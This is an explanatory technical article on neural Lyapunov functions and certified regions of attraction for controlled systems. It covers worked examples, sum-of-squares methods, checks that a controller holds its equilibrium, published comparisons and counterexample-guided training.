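# Neural Lyapunov functions and certified regions of attraction for learned and controlled systems

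## What a Lyapunov function proves and over which region

A Lyapunov function assigns a number, like stored energy, to every state of a dynamical system. If that number falls steadily as the system moves, the system must settle at its resting point. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis. It drew little notice for decades, until Cold War engineers found that it could handle aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for other methods. The method doesn't require solving the equations of motion, but there is no general recipe for finding the function. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, often together with a neural controller, and then try to prove that the trained function falls along the system's motion. Any such proof covers a particular set of states, which is easy to mistake for a larger one.

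### States, controllers and stability

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the laws of motion, determines its future. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The dynamics are the laws of motion, written dx/dt = f(x) in continuous time or x(t+1) = f(x(t)) in discrete time, and a trajectory is the path the state follows. A controller is a rule u = π(x) that turns the current state into an input, such as a motor torque, for the machine or process being controlled, called the plant. Substituting this rule into the plant's equation dx/dt = f(x, u) gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. A Lyapunov proof for a controlled system is always a proof about the closed loop. From here on, f denotes the closed-loop dynamics.

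An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop remains if undisturbed. In continuous time f is zero there, and in discrete time f maps the state to itself. Most theorems are stated for an equilibrium at the origin, x = 0, because a shift of coordinates can move it there.

The origin is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it, and exponentially stable if the distance to the origin also shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. All three properties concern some neighbourhood of the origin, which may be very small. The region of attraction, or true basin, is the set of all starting states from which the trajectory converges to the origin. An asymptotically stable origin is globally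 asymptotically stable when this region is the whole space.

### Lyapunov's theorem

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), an MIT course text, starts from the energy of a damped pendulum. Friction changes the energy at the rate −b(dθ/dt)², where b is the damping coefficient and θ the angle, so energy never increases and the pendulum ends up at rest. Lyapunov generalized this argument to any function V with the right shape, which need not be physical energy.

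In continuous time, the theorem assumes a continuously differentiable function V on an open set D around the origin, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the vector of partial derivatives of V. If ∇V·f ≤ 0 throughout D, the origin is stable. If ∇V·f < 0 everywhere in D except the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable. This strict inequality is called the decrease condition. Checking it at a state requires only the values of ∇V and f there, not a trajectory.

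Let α be the minimum of V on a small sphere around the origin inside D, which is positive. A trajectory that starts inside the sphere with V below α cannot cross it, because V would have to rise to at least α, so the origin is stable. V also keeps decreasing along the trajectory but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. That limit must be zero, which means the trajectory converges to the origin. If the limit were positive, the trajectory would stay in a shell that excludes the origin, where V decreases at least at some fixed positive rate, and V would fall below its limit in finite time.

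The pendulum's energy does not meet the strict condition, because its rate of change is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still at the end of a swing. LaSalle's invariance principle relaxes that condition by allowing ∇V·f to be zero at some states, provided that the system cannot remain among them except at the equilibrium.

In discrete time, V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 replaces the condition on the derivative. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the theorem with a similar proof. V then needs to be continuous but not differentiable. This matters for neural networks because those built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), have kinks where no gradient exists. For this reason, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) rules out ReLU networks as V for continuous-time systems and uses smooth tanh units instead. In discrete time, however,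 the state moves in jumps, so it can leap over a boundary that a continuous trajectory would have to cross, and a proof has to account for where each step lands.

The converse also holds, so every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function. A failed search is therefore not evidence against stability, since a Lyapunov function may exist outside the class of functions searched.

### One equation, worked through

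The one-variable equation dx/dt = −x + x³ shows most of what can happen. Its right-hand side is −x(1 − x²), so it has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1. Between −1 and 1 the state moves towards 0. Beyond ±1 the cubic term dominates and the state diverges. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 reaches about 0.60 after one unit of time and 0.10 after three. One that starts at 2 goes to infinity at t = ½ ln(4/3) (about 0.14). The true basin of attraction of the origin is therefore the open interval (−1, 1).

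Now take V = x². Its rate of change along the motion is

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. It is zero at the three equilibria and positive beyond ±1. By Lyapunov's theorem the origin is asymptotically stable.

A sublevel set of V is the set of states where V is at most some number c. For V = x², it is the interval from −√c to √c. A set is forward-invariant if trajectories that start in it never leave. Suppose a sublevel set is bounded and the decrease condition holds everywhere on it except the origin. Then the set is forward-invariant, because V would have to rise above c for a trajectory to leave. Every trajectory that starts in the set also converges to the origin, so the set lies inside the true basin of attraction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) state this as a corollary of Lyapunov's theorem in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and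 Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, and look for the largest level c that works, defined as a supremum.

In the example, every c below 1 works, and the union of the resulting intervals is (−1, 1), so V = x² recovers the entire basin. The supremum c = 1 fails because the closed set at that level is [−1, 1], whose endpoints are equilibria, so trajectories that start there stay there. A reported maximal level is therefore safe only if it is reduced slightly.

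The sublevel set must also be bounded. For the same equation, V = x²e^(−x²) is positive away from the origin, and its rate of change, −2x²(1 − x²)²e^(−x²), is negative everywhere except at the three equilibria. Yet the trajectory from x = 2 escapes to infinity while V decreases, because V approaches zero at large x and its low sublevel sets therefore include states arbitrarily far from the origin. Global versions of the theorem exclude such cases by requiring that V grow without limit as the state does.

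### Four sets that are easy to confuse

The sampled domain is the bounded set from which training states are drawn. The verified domain is the bounded set on which the Lyapunov conditions have been proved at every state, apart from any stated exclusion. The certified region is the part of the verified domain from which trajectories have been proved to converge or to enter a stated small set. The true basin depends only on the closed loop, not on the choice of V.

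The exclusion is allowed because the decrease in V approaches zero near the equilibrium, and tiny negative numbers are hard for solvers to distinguish from zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the origin out of their check. They point out that, under further conditions, the check can still establish practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up close to the equilibrium, but it does not establish asymptotic stability.

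SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a tutorial for a Julia software package, trains a neural V for dx/dt = f(x) = −x + x³ on the domain [−2, 2], sampled at grid points 0.1 apart. No function could meet the decrease condition on all of that domain, because f, and therefore ∇V·f, is zero at ±1. The training objective therefore penalises a rising V only where V ≤ 1. Evaluating the trained V at steps of 0.001 gives a sublevel set {V ≤ 1} that runs from −0.788 to 0.821, which lies inside (−1, 1), as the tutorial notes. These 4,001 evaluations leave the gaps between points unchecked, so the tutorial has no verified domain and its region is an estimate rather than a certified region of attraction.

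Suppose an analyst uses the algebra above to prove that V = x² satisfies the decrease condition at every state in [−0.9, 0.7] except the origin, perhaps choosing that interval because it is a sensor's range. The largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the interval has c = 0.49, so the certified region is [−0.7, 0.7].

```
                  -2        -1         0         1         2
                   |---------|---------|---------|---------|
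Sampled domain     [=======================================]
True basin                   (===================)
Verified domain               [===============]
Certified region                [=============]
```

This proof guarantees convergence only from states in [−0.7, 0.7]. The state 1.5 is in the sampled domain but diverges. The state 0.95 converges but has not been checked. The state −0.8 converges and passes the check, but the sublevel-set argument does not cover it, because verifying a box does not by itself prove that every trajectory starting in the box converges.

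Published papers blur these distinctions. Tedrake, like Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, uses "region of attraction" only for the full set of converging states. Chang and colleagues apply it to any subset around the origin that the system never leaves, so each suitable level set of V counts as one. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses when it reports the size of a region of attraction. Papers also treat the sampled domain differently. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), many earlier methods fix a domain in advance and enforce the Lyapunov condition over it, which limits the certified region before training begins.

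### Quadratic functions from linearisation

The oldest systematic way to obtain V is to linearize the dynamics at the origin. Near the origin, f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin and the remainder g shrinks faster than x. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the origin is asymptotically stable. (In discrete time, every eigenvalue must have absolute value below 1.) The analyst then picks a positive definite matrix Q, usually the identity, solves the linear equation AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, and takes V(x) = xᵀPx. In the running example, A = −1, so choosing Q = 1 gives P = ½ and V(x) = ½x², which matches the earlier function up to a constant factor.

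If the controller also has to be designed, the usual choice is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear feedback that minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised plant. The minimum cost is a quadratic function of the starting state, and Tedrake recommends it as a candidate V for the nonlinear system.

Linearisation shows that a basin exists but not how large it is. The analyst has to go back to the nonlinear f and find how far from the equilibrium xᵀPx keeps decreasing along trajectories, which is often not far. The sublevel sets of a quadratic are ellipsoids, which fit a curved or lopsided basin badly. The quadratic recovers the whole basin in the running example because that system is one-dimensional and symmetric. The linearisation test is inconclusive when A has an eigenvalue with zero real part and none with a positive real part. For example, dx/dt = −x³ is stable, as V = x²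 shows, but its linearisation is dx/dt = 0.

### Polynomial functions from sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere. Looking for such a form is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices for which efficient solvers exist. In sum-of-squares programming the coefficients of a polynomial V are unknowns, and the solver looks for values that make both V and −∇V·f sums of squares. To prove decrease only on the sublevel set {V ≤ ρ}, the analyst adds a multiplier polynomial λ, also a sum of squares, and asks that

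−∇V·f + λ(V − ρ)

be a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ ρ the added term is zero or negative, so −∇V·f must be nonnegative without its help.

The calculation for the running example can be done by hand. With V = x² and λ = 2x², the expression becomes 2x² − 2x⁴ + 2x²(x² − ρ) = 2(1 − ρ)x², which is a square for every ρ below 1. This proves strict decrease on the entire sublevel set without sampling. For ρ = 0.49, it also shows that V falls at a rate of at least 1.02 times its current value.

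Tedrake reports that the method works surprisingly well in practice, and it can certify regions that are not convex. The problem is convex when V is fixed, but not when V and λ are both unknown, because their coefficients multiply each other. The usual remedy is to alternate between solving for one and solving for the other, which is not guaranteed to reach the best answer. The dynamics must also be polynomial. Sines and cosines of joint angles can be replaced with new variables s and c, where s² + c² = 1, but this substitution does not work for a rotary spring, whose torque depends on the angle itself, or for a controller made of tanh units. Chang and colleagues add that the programs grow quickly with the size of the problem and that numerical sensitivity makes it hard to find solutions that fully satisfy the conditions. The method also misses nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of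 squares.

### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

A more basic obstacle is that the polynomial may not exist. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave a two-line example in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

The origin is globally asymptotically stable. The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves this, since its rate of change is −2[x₂² + x₁²(1 − x₂ + x₂²)]/(1 + x₁²), which is negative everywhere except the origin because 1 − x₂ + x₂² is at least ¾.

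No polynomial can do the same over the whole plane. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) attributes this to fast growth far from the origin, which the exact solution shows. The trajectory that starts at (k, αk), with k > 1 and α > 0, reaches (e^(α(k−1)), α) after time ln k. For k = 10 and α = 1, it goes from (10, 10) to roughly (8103, 1) before it heads back toward the origin. At the starting point, a polynomial V is at most some power of k. At the later point, the first coordinate is exponential in k, and a polynomial that is positive away from the origin must grow with x₁ for all but finitely many values of α. For large k, V would therefore increase between the two points, but a Lyapunov function must decrease along trajectories. The logarithm in the working V offsets the exponential growth, so that V falls from 104.6 at (10, 10) to 19.0 at (8103, 1).

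Chang and colleagues cite results of this kind as a reason to prefer neural networks. This argument is weaker than it looks because a neural certificate covers a bounded domain, where polynomials work much better than they do globally. For the system above, even the quadratic x₁² + x₂² decreases along trajectories in every disc of radius below √6.75, about 2.6. More generally, Peet (2007), in *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions*, proved that a sufficiently smooth system that is exponentially stable on a bounded region has a polynomial Lyapunov function there. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) strengthens this result for polynomial systems by showing that the function can be a sum of squares with a computable bound on its degree. Peet's 2007 proof builds on the fact that polynomials, like neural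 networks, can approximate any continuous function on a closed bounded set.

A polynomial Lyapunov function can fail to exist near an equilibrium only where stability is slower than exponential. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, constructed a system of degree seven in two variables where this happens. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, reduced the degree to three, and the Lean proof checker has confirmed their proof. Their system has no Lyapunov function near the origin that is real-analytic, that is, equal to its own power series around each point. A network of tanh units is also real-analytic, so it fails on that system too unless the analyst excludes a neighbourhood of the origin.

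The better argument for neural networks is practical. The polynomial guaranteed by Peet's theorem may have a degree far too high for a semidefinite solver. Gradient descent can adjust V and the controller together, whereas searching for both at once in the sum-of-squares formulation creates products of unknowns. Gradient descent also works with sines, saturations and neural controllers as they are. But training provides no proof, only a V that met the Lyapunov conditions at the states tested. A sum-of-squares solver returns the squares along with V, so anyone can expand them and check the result, up to rounding error.

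## Specifying the system, equilibrium, input limits and domain before training

The decrease condition involves both f and V, and f depends on choices made before training. People choose a plant model with numerical constants, a state x* where the system should settle, the input u* that holds it there, the actuator limits, continuous or discrete time, the measurements the controller receives, and a bounded domain. A certificate applies only to that combination. Papers often omit one of these, and in at least two published methods the controller did not hold the system at the state the certificate was about.

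### The plant model and the time step

Write F(x, u) for the plant, so that f(x) = F(x, π(x)). The running example becomes a plant with one parameter and one input:

dx/dt = −ax + x³ + u,

where a = 1 and u = 0 give the original equation. With u = 0 and V = x², V changes at the rate −2x²(a − x²), so it falls only where 0 < |x| < √a. If a is really 0.8, the state 0.9 diverges, although a proof for a = 1 covers it. The smaller region [−0.7, 0.7] remains valid for any a above 0.49.

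The model may itself be a neural network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) fitted a network to data from a simulated pendulum, then verified the Lyapunov condition for that network over angles from 0 to 2π and speeds from −5 to 5. The controller also swung up and balanced the pendulum in simulations of the original equations, but the proof covers only the fitted network.

A continuous-time proof may not hold for a model that moves in discrete steps. A discrete-time version of the running example is x(t+h) = x + h(−x + x³), with step length h. For any h up to 2, V = x² still falls wherever 0 < |x| < 1. At h = 2.5, each step multiplies a small x by about −1.5, so the origin is unstable.

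### The controller must output u* at x*

The state x* is an equilibrium of the closed loop only if the controller's output there keeps the plant at x*, which means that F(x*, π(x*)) equals 0 in continuous time or x* in discrete time. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the discrete-time version among its assumptions. The required input u* is zero for an upright pendulum but often nonzero for other systems. A hovering quadrotor needs each of its four rotors to carry a quarter of its weight, so a controller that output zero at the hover point would switch the rotors off.

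If x* is not an equilibrium, no choice of V can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. A trajectory that starts at x* moves away from it, and since V is zero at x* and positive elsewhere, V must rise along that trajectory. The decrease condition therefore fails at states arbitrarily close to x*.

An excluded neighbourhood can hide this failure. If a controller for the running example (with a = 1) outputs 0.1 everywhere, the closed loop settles at about 0.101, and V = x² rises at every state between 0 and that point. A verifier finds this violation if it checks all of [−0.7, 0.7], but misses it if it skips |x| < 0.11.

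Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in trained networks when they reran two earlier methods in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*. The verifiers in those methods skip a ball around the equilibrium, with radius 0.2 for a pendulum and 0.1 for a vehicle following a path. Some candidates that passed had their minimum slightly away from the equilibrium, and others were not Lyapunov functions.

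The usual remedy is to build the condition into the controller's formula. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, u_lo, u_up),

where φ is a neural network and clamp cuts off any value outside the actuator's limits. At x* the two network terms cancel and leave u*, whatever the weights are, so training cannot break the condition. The formula works only if u* lies within the limits. Li, Zhong and colleagues, who wrote *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a smooth version for limits of ±c:

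π(x) = c·tanh(φ(x) − φ(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)).

Lu and colleagues write one earlier controller as u_amp·tanh(K(x − x*)) + u*, where K is a matrix of gains and u_amp is the actuator's limit. This controller outputs u* at x*, but its range is centred on u* instead of zero, so it can exceed the limit on one side when u* is not zero.

### Two published methods that broke the condition

Li and colleagues report that the code released with *Neural Lyapunov Control* uses a controller without a constant term for both the pendulum and path following. Omitting the term is correct for the pendulum, where u* = 0, but wrong for path following. An open issue on the code's GitHub page describes the same fault.

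The published equations show why. The vehicle should follow a circle of radius 1, and the state consists of its distance error d and its angle error θ. The angle error changes at the rate

v·tan(u)/L − vκ·cos(θ)/(1 − dκ),

where v is the speed, L the wheelbase, κ the curvature of the path and u the steering angle. On the path, where both errors are zero, this rate is zero only if tan(u*) = Lκ. The learned law in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* is u = −0.8471d − 1.6414θ, which gives u = 0 there. With its wheels straight, the vehicle leaves the circle along a tangent.

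The appendix gives no value for L. If L were 1, the closed loop would have its equilibrium about 0.64 from the path, inside the disc of radius 0.8 on which Chang and colleagues report a valid Lyapunov function. No V could pass a check on that disc, because ∇V·f is zero, not negative, at every equilibrium. The code may have used other constants or equations, but readers cannot tell which from the paper.

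The appendix has a similar gap for a ducted fan, a small hovering aircraft. The vertical equation includes gravity, but neither control law has a constant term to offset it. The inputs may stand for thrust beyond what hovering needs, which would make this only a matter of notation, but the appendix does not define them that way.

The second method, from *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2024), keeps the input within its limits with a tanh output layer or, for more complicated limits, a weighted average of the corners of the allowed set. Neither design forces the output at the origin to equal u*. Li and colleagues tested the released checkpoints and found that none met this condition. Both the double integrator and the Van der Pol oscillator require u(0) = 0. The controller for the double integrator, a frictionless mass pushed by a force, gave u(0)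 = 0.3733. Since the input limit is 1, it applies 37% of full force when the mass should be at rest. The controller for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, gave u(0) = −0.0633.

Wang and Fazlyab exclude a small ball around the origin from their verification, and a violation of this kind always extends into that ball. Li and colleagues call the convergence guarantees of both methods unsound and omitted both from their experiments. They are right about convergence to x*, but a weaker guarantee can still hold. If V decreases everywhere in a suitable sublevel set outside the ball, trajectories from that set still reach the ball. Li and colleagues' own certificate also proves only that trajectories enter a small set around x*, though their controller does make x* an equilibrium.

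Wang and Fazlyab last revised their paper on 1 August 2024, before the 2025 report of the fault. Neither they nor Chang and colleagues appear to have published a reply.

### How input limits decide the difficulty

An actuator limit restricts the region that any controller can stabilise, regardless of the choice of V. In the running example with a = 1, a state x > 1 can return only if the input can overcome x³ − x. With |u| ≤ 1, every controller fails from about x = 1.32 outwards, and raising the limit to |u| ≤ 6 moves that boundary to x = 2.

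For a pendulum with mass m and length l, the natural unit of torque is mgl, the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. A motor limited to 8.15 mgl can easily lift the pendulum from any angle. A motor limited to 1.02 mgl can still hold it at any angle, but has only 0.02 mgl to spare when the pendulum is horizontal, compared with 7.15 mgl for the stronger motor. A motor limited to mgl/3 can hold the pendulum only within 19.5° of upright. If the pendulum is at rest further out, it will fall whatever the controller does, and the motor can only get it back up by swinging it.

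Li et al. ran their own method and those of Yang et al. and Shi et al. at the two higher limits, with five random seeds each. The table shows the mean area of the region each method found and the number of successful runs.

| Torque limit | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.15 mgl | 70.6 (5 of 5) | 487.5 (4 of 5) | 2,946.5 (5 of 5) |
| 1.02 mgl | 217.3 (3 of 5) | 306.3 (2 of 5) | 1,169.2 (5 of 5) |

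The tighter limit made both older methods fail more often. The newest method's region is 42 times as large as that of Yang and colleagues at the loose limit, but only 5.4 times as large at the tight one. The region in the first column is larger with the weaker motor. A stronger motor can do everything a weaker one can, so this difference must come from training. The comparison also mixes continuous time for the newest method with discrete time for the other two.

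Some published pendulum results assume no torque limit. Yang and colleagues list Chang and colleagues among those who used a limit of 8.15 mgl, but the control law in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*, u = −23.1717θ − 6.7996 dθ/dt, has no clamp. With the constants given there, mgl is about 0.74, so 8.15 mgl is a torque of 6.0. The law exceeds that torque when the pendulum is at rest only 15° from upright. At the edge of the domain, a disc of radius 6, the torque reaches up to 145, or nearly 200 mgl.

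A fixed input limit can also be more restrictive for some systems than others within one experiment. Lu and colleagues cap the torque at 20 while varying the pendulum's mass and length, so the limit ranges from about 1.1 to 5.1 mgl. They average the resulting areas over all the successful cases.

### Output feedback doubles the state

Many controllers do not receive the full state. In output feedback, the controller receives only a measurement y = h(x), such as the pendulum's angle without its speed, and an observer keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state. Yang and colleagues train a neural observer of the form

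x̂(t+1) = F(x̂, u) + φ_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0).

The first term predicts the next state from the model, and the other two correct the prediction using the measurement. When the estimate is exact, y equals h(x̂), so the two correction terms cancel and the estimate stays exact. Subtracting φ(x*) in the controller similarly keeps x* an equilibrium.

Because the controller acts on the estimate x̂, the plant's next state depends on both x and x̂, so V must be a function of both. Yang and colleagues combine x with the estimation error e = x̂ − x, and the equilibrium becomes x = x*, e = 0. A plant with n state variables therefore needs a certificate in 2n dimensions, or four for the pendulum. Their quadrotor, which flies in a vertical plane, has six state variables in the full-state feedback task. In the output-feedback task, it only has to hold a constant height using a lidar sensor,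 which leaves four state variables and a certificate in eight dimensions.

The certified region is then a set of pairs of starting state and starting error. For the pendulum limited to mgl/3, the domain allows an initial angle error of at most 0.1π (18°), and the certified region lies within that domain. A plot of angle against speed at zero error shows only one slice of the region. The guarantee covers only errors in the initial estimate, not sensor noise. With the limit raised to 1.36 mgl, Yang and colleagues used a domain 1.75 times as wide in each of the four directions, with 9.4 times the volume.

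### The domain caps the reported region

For the pendulum with full-state feedback, Yang and colleagues use a box from −12 to 12 in both angle and speed, with an area of 576. Chang and colleagues use a disc of radius 6, with an area of 113. Li and colleagues let the domain grow during training and report a certified region with an area of 2,946.5, which is too large to fit in either of the other domains.

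The choice of coordinates also affects the area. An angle of 12 radians is almost two full turns. In these coordinates, a pendulum that is upright after one full turn is not at the equilibrium, and the controller has to unwind it. Much of a large area may therefore repeat the same physical positions.

The domain must also stay within the region where the model is valid. In the path-following equation for a unit circle, the denominator 1 − d reaches zero at d = 1, the centre of the circle, so the domain must keep d below 1.

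### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find the equations, every constant, the time step if there is one, x*, u*, the input limits, the measurements and the domain. If any is missing, the result cannot be reproduced from the paper.
2. Load the released controller and compute F(x*, π(x*)). Up to rounding, the answer should be zero in continuous time and x* in discrete time. This one line of code would have exposed the wrong checkpoints described above.
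3. Read the controller's formula. If it has no constant term, confirm that u* = 0 in the coordinates used.
4. Check that u* lies inside the input limits, and evaluate the controller at the corners of the domain to see whether it respects them.
5. Convert the limit into a natural unit, such as mgl for a pendulum or the vehicle's weight for a quadrotor, before comparing regions between papers.
6. For output feedback, confirm that V takes both the state and the estimation error as inputs, and look up the largest initial error that the certified region allows.
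7. Compare the domain in the code with the one in the paper, since Yang and colleagues found a released program that checked a much smaller set than its paper described. Note the size of any excluded neighbourhood.

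## Training a candidate Lyapunov function

The analyst fixes the plant, equilibrium, input limits and domain before training. A neural network with weights θ represents V, and often a second network represents the controller π. A loss function measures how badly the pair violates the Lyapunov conditions at a set of states, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training needs no examples of correct V values, because the loss depends only on V, its gradient and f at each state. Training produces a candidate function that still needs a proof.

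### The Lyapunov risk

Chang and colleagues minimise a loss that they call the Lyapunov risk:

L(θ, π) = E[max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x))] + V(0)²

Here E is the average over states x sampled at random from the domain. The first term is positive only where V is negative, and the second only where V rises along the motion. The last term penalises any nonzero value of V at the equilibrium. Because f includes the controller, reducing the second term changes both networks. Every true Lyapunov function on the domain has zero risk.

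Nobody can evaluate that average exactly for a typical network, so the training program draws N states x₁, …, x_N and minimises

L_N(θ, π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

L_N averages to L over many random draws, but a single draw can be far off. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x² on the domain [−2, 2], the exact risk is 58/15, or about 3.87, and all of it comes from states with |x| > 1. Four samples at ±0.5 and ±1.5 give an estimate of 2.81, while any four samples between −1 and 1 give zero.

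Setting V = 0 everywhere also gives zero risk, which is an unwanted solution. Multiplying V by 0.001 cuts the second term by a factor of 1,000 without correcting any violation. Later methods add margins to prevent this. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) penalise a state unless V is at least 0.01 and falls at a rate of at least 0.01. Their loss keeps a slight downward slope beyond that margin, so training continues to move V away from a violation. A constant margin cannot hold near the equilibrium, where both V and its rate of change approach zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead use a positivity margin that grows with distance from the origin, up to a cap.

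Chang and colleagues can also add the average of ‖x‖ − αV(x) to the risk to enlarge the region, where α is a tuning constant. In the printed formula, only −αV(x) depends on the weights, so the term just rewards larger values of V at the samples.

### What the form of the network guarantees

Chang and colleagues use a plain tanh network for V, which guarantees none of the Lyapunov conditions. Their solver checks positivity and decrease outside a small ball, but only the penalty V(0)² keeps V close to zero at the equilibrium. Setting V(x) = g(x) − g(0), where g is any network, makes V(0) exactly zero. Abate and colleagues get the same result by removing the constant terms from the network and choosing activation functions that are zero at zero. Positivity and decrease must still be proved.

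Yang and colleagues build in positivity as well:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

Here φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at x* because εI + RᵀR is positive definite. This leaves only the decrease condition to satisfy. The absolute values make V nondifferentiable at some points, which is not a problem in discrete time.

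The same matrix gives a quadratic alternative, V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*). Yang and colleagues say that quadratics are often easier to train and interpret, and they use them for their quadrotors, as do Shi and colleagues. In those results the controller and any observer are neural networks, but V is not.

Other designs restrict the shape of V further. An input-convex network has nonnegative weights between its hidden layers, which makes its output h a convex function of the state. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use max(0, h(x) − h(0)) plus a small multiple of a norm or squared norm, so every sublevel set is convex. They also test a PLNet, which has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². The network G stretches the distance between any two states by a factor of at least μ and at most ν. As a result,

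½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

With the settings μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the farthest point on the edge of a sublevel set is at most four times as far from the origin as the nearest.

A positive V can still have local minima away from the equilibrium. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye et al., 2026) gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx), which has a local maximum near x = 0.56 and a local minimum near x = 0.90. In the running example, states between those points move towards 0, so V rises even though they converge. At x = 0.7, it rises at a rate of about 0.57. No controller can make V decrease at the local minimum, because ∇V is zero there and so is ∇V·f. Training can even make the controller worse, because driving states into the local minimum lowers the loss.

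PolarNet avoids local minima away from the origin by setting V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is a smooth invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Zhong and colleagues trained a controller for a two-state system designed to expose the problem of extra minima. With an existing network form, V developed several minima and simulated trajectories failed to reach the origin. With PolarNet and otherwise identical settings, the controller stabilised the system in simulation. Zhong and colleagues call PolarNet the first architecture to guarantee a single critical point. However, the input-convex and PLNet forms above also rule out local minima away from the origin, as does any positive definite quadratic.

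Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms of Lyapunov function on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, with five random seeds each. The neural forms had similar numbers of parameters. For the quadratic form, they trained only the controller. The table shows the mean certified area inside the original training box, with failed runs counted as zero, and the mean number of training rounds before the verifier accepted a candidate for the pendulum.

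| Form of V | Left to prove | Pendulum area | Path-tracking area | Pendulum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) − g(0) | Positivity, decrease | 40.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| max(0, g(x) − g(0)) plus a norm | Decrease | 24.5 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Input-convex plus a norm | Decrease | 50.4 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Input-convex plus a squared norm | Decrease | 33.6 | 9.3 | 5.3 (4 of 5 runs) |
| PLNet | Decrease | 132.3 | 13.6 | 1.0 |
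| Quadratic | Decrease | 60.5 | 12.1 | 1.0 |

Building in positivity did not help by itself, since adding a norm to the ordinary network made it do worse on both systems. The quadratic beat every neural form except PLNet, whose shape limits seem to matter. On the pendulum, with one seed per setting, raising ν from 1 to 16 with μ fixed at 0.5 cut the area from 262 to 64. The pattern was less regular for path tracking. On these two small systems, a more flexible V usually gave a smaller certified region, although a flexible function can in principle fit the basin better.

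### The counterexample-guided loop

Random samples miss small violations, so most methods search for them and train on what they find. This is counterexample-guided training, or CEGIS (counterexample-guided inductive synthesis):

1. Choose a starting controller and V, and store a set of random states from the domain.
2. Run gradient descent on the loss over the stored states.
3. Search the domain for counterexamples to the current V.
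4. If the search finds any, add them to the stored states and return to step 2.
5. If a sound solver reports that there are none, stop. If a PGD search finds none, run a verifier, and return to step 2 if it fails.

A version of the running example with one trainable number shows the loop at work. Let V = x² − sx⁴ on [−0.9, 0.9], so that

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²)(1 − 2sx²).

Training starts with s = 1 and samples at ±0.3 and ±0.6. V falls at all four, so the loss is zero. A search of the interval finds that V rises at a rate of 0.19 at x = ±0.888. Training with these states added and a margin of 0.01 lowers s to about 0.615. The last factor is then positive throughout the interval, so the candidate satisfies the decrease condition everywhere except the origin. Without the margin, training could stop at s = 0.634, where V's rate of change is zero at ±0.888 and still positive at ±0.9.

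Abate and colleagues ran the loop on the two-variable system from the first section that has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. On a disc of radius 100, it succeeded in three rounds with two counterexamples. Their network had one hidden layer with squared activations and no constant terms, so V was a quadratic form. One quadratic that works on this disc is x₁² + 2500x₂². Its largest sublevel set inside the disc reaches 100 along the x₁ axis but only 2 along the x₂ axis, so success on a large disc does not guarantee a large certified region.

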